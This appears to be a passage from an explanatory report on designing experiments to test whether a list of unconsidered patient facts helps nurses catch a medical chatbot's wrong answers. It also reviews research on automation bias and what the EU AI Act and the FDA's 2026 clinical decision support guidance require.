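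The team should choose its main comparison in advance. If it compares each of four displays with no display and wants to keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5%, it can allow each comparison a 1.25% risk. Each group then needs about 1,130 independent judgements of wrong answers instead of 796.

A test of this size can still miss a modest drop in how often nurses accept right answers. With as many right answers as wrong ones, the margin of error on the difference in acceptance is about five percentage points either way, so if the list made nurses reject four more right answers in every 100, the difference could easily fail to reach significance. The team should therefore report the range of drops consistent with the data, not just that it found no significant drop.

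### Why ratings can't replace decisions

Asking nurses whether they trust the list or find it helpful would not show whether they will phone, because a nurse could phone every time or never, regardless of whether they trust it. A survey would be much cheaper, and 50 replies would look like a clear result, but they would measure only attitudes.

Palod and colleagues' results show how often people judged an answer correctly when they called its explanation helpful and when they didn't.

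| Explanation | Called helpful | Judged correctly, if helpful | Judged correctly, if unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 83.0% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 64.0% | 50.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 64.0% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 55.8% | 66.7% |

A team that chose a display by its helpfulness ratings would have kept the one-sided explanation and dropped the trace, although people judged slightly more answers correctly with the trace (60.4%, compared with 58.3%). The last two columns show a bigger problem with ratings. People judged answers more accurately when they called a two-sided explanation helpful, but less accurately when they called a trace helpful. The groups are small, and the 11-point difference for traces could be due to chance. Still, if the same rating can go with better decisions on one display and worse on another, a team can't work out accuracy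 from helpfulness ratings.

Palod and colleagues also review earlier work on this problem. In a 2024 study by Sharma and others, people who saw an explanation on its own rated unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as faithful ones. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found in 2020 that confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's reliability but didn't make their decisions more accurate. For example, people could rightly trust answers marked 90% more than those marked 60%, but still be unable to tell which of the answers marked 90% were wrong.

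Researchers sometimes use a proxy task instead, an easier task that stands in for the real decision. For example, they may show people an explanation and ask them to predict the model's answer. A nurse who reads that ibuprofen relieves osteoarthritis and that the patient has no allergy could correctly predict that the chatbot will recommend ibuprofen, yet still miss the patient's ulcer. The quiz that researchers gave PatchLens users on how language models work has the same limit, because a person can understand a model and still accept its mistakes.

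The hospital's own experiment is also partly a proxy, because the patients are invented and nobody gets hurt if a nurse chooses wrongly. She may be less careful than usual, or more careful because she knows the team is watching. But she makes the same kind of decision as on the ward, with the same knowledge, so the result should predict how nurses decide there better than a rating would.

Ratings can help explain why a display failed. If nurses with the list accept as many dangerous answers as nurses without it, their comments may show that they didn't notice the list or that they took "not considered" to mean "not relevant". Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether people check answers, for example by clicking on sources or asking follow-up questions. They note that people who rely heavily on a system and rarely check it may be overrelying even when the usual measures look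 fine. This could happen on a ward where the chatbot has been right so far.

The opinion questions need to come last because they can change the decisions. If the team asks a nurse how convincing the reasoning is before she decides about the drug, the question prompts her to examine the reasoning, and nobody will ask her that on an ordinary shift.

### Repeating the test after weeks of use

The first test shows how nurses respond to the list when it is new. After a month, they may have stopped reading it because most of its warnings turned up no problem, or they may have started to treat an empty list as permission to accept the answer. These problems need different remedies, so the team should measure them separately. If nurses have stopped reading the list, they will accept more wrong answers than before even when it names the ulcer. If they treat an empty list as permission, they will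 accept more wrong answers when it is empty than nurses without a list do. The group without the list also has to continue for the whole month, since nurses may become less careful with the chatbot whatever it displays.

Wrong answers should also be much rarer in this phase than in the first test, because people tend to miss more of what they rarely see. Suppose each nurse asks 20 practice questions per shift and one answer in 20 is deliberately wrong. After 20 shifts, she will have judged 20 wrong answers. If *ρ* is 0.1, the team needs 116 nurses in each group to detect the same fall from 54% to 47%. Each group will have to judge over 46,000 answers to produce about 2,300 judgements of wrong ones. Most hospitals would have to run a smaller study that could detect only a large change.

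Planting wrong answers among questions about real patients would make the test more realistic, but a patient could be harmed if the software failed to reveal even one planted error before the nurse gave the drug. Invented patients are safer, although nurses may take less care with them.

Some effects take longer to appear than wrong decisions do. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who depend on AI for their thinking can lose the skills and motivation to manage without it. At the end of the month, the team could switch the list off for a few questions and check whether nurses who had used it forget contraindications that the other group remembers. Alattal and colleagues recommend observing practitioners with these systems for longer than their pilot study allowed.

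### What EU and US rules ask for

In the European Union, the closest rules to this test are Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act. They apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that a general chatbot doesn't enter just because a nurse uses it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the deployer (the organisation using it, here the hospital) to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

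According to the European Commission's page, Article 14 makes the company supplying the system (the provider) responsible for enabling the people who oversee it to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically, called "automation bias". The article mentions this bias particularly for systems that give recommendations. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

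Neither article applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for products that Annex I covers.

Neither Article 14 nor the opening paragraph of Article 13 requires evidence that people make better decisions with the display. The Act deals with testing in Article 9, so these two provisions don't settle what the Act as a whole requires. Article 14 does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a provider could use the results of a decision test as evidence that they can. But the text doesn't specify how many wrong outputs a person has to catch for oversight to count as effective.

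*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard it is to enforce the duty to keep people aware of automation bias. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider might try to meet the duty with a notice telling nurses not to rely too much on the chatbot. Such general warnings have had weak and mixed effects in experiments, and a nurse who knows about automation bias may still have no way to tell which answer is wrong.

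The FDA's 2026 guidance goes into more detail about what health professionals need in order to review the basis of a recommendation independently, which is one of its conditions for leaving software outside medical-device regulation. It recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input
- a plain-language account of its method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
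- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the input.

The last item is similar to the hospital's list, since a nurse can't properly judge a recommendation without knowing that the software never received part of the record. The guidance also advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the reader.

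The FDA lists software that alerts professionals to drug interactions as an example of what can fall outside device regulation if it meets all the conditions. Under the guidance, such software should link directly to a trusted, current source. Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations and automation bias increases under time pressure. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation by Faruq and Deoras (2026), explains that the agency now considers urgency when it assesses independent review, rather than under another condition. A list that nurses could use properly only in a quiet room would be a poor fit for the independent review condition on a busy ward.

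The guidance comes closer than the two EU articles to asking for a test with users. It says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to check whether their software allows independent review. It doesn't say what such a test should measure, and the validation studies it mentions concern the algorithm and its recommendations. A developer could therefore show that the software is usually right, and that professionals can find and understand its reasons, without showing that they reject more of its bad recommendations. The guidance is also non-binding, and it doesn't cover the requirements for software that does count as a device. Any software that gives such recommendations to patients or caregivers counts as one, so opening the nurses' chatbot to patients would change its legal position even if the display stayed the same.
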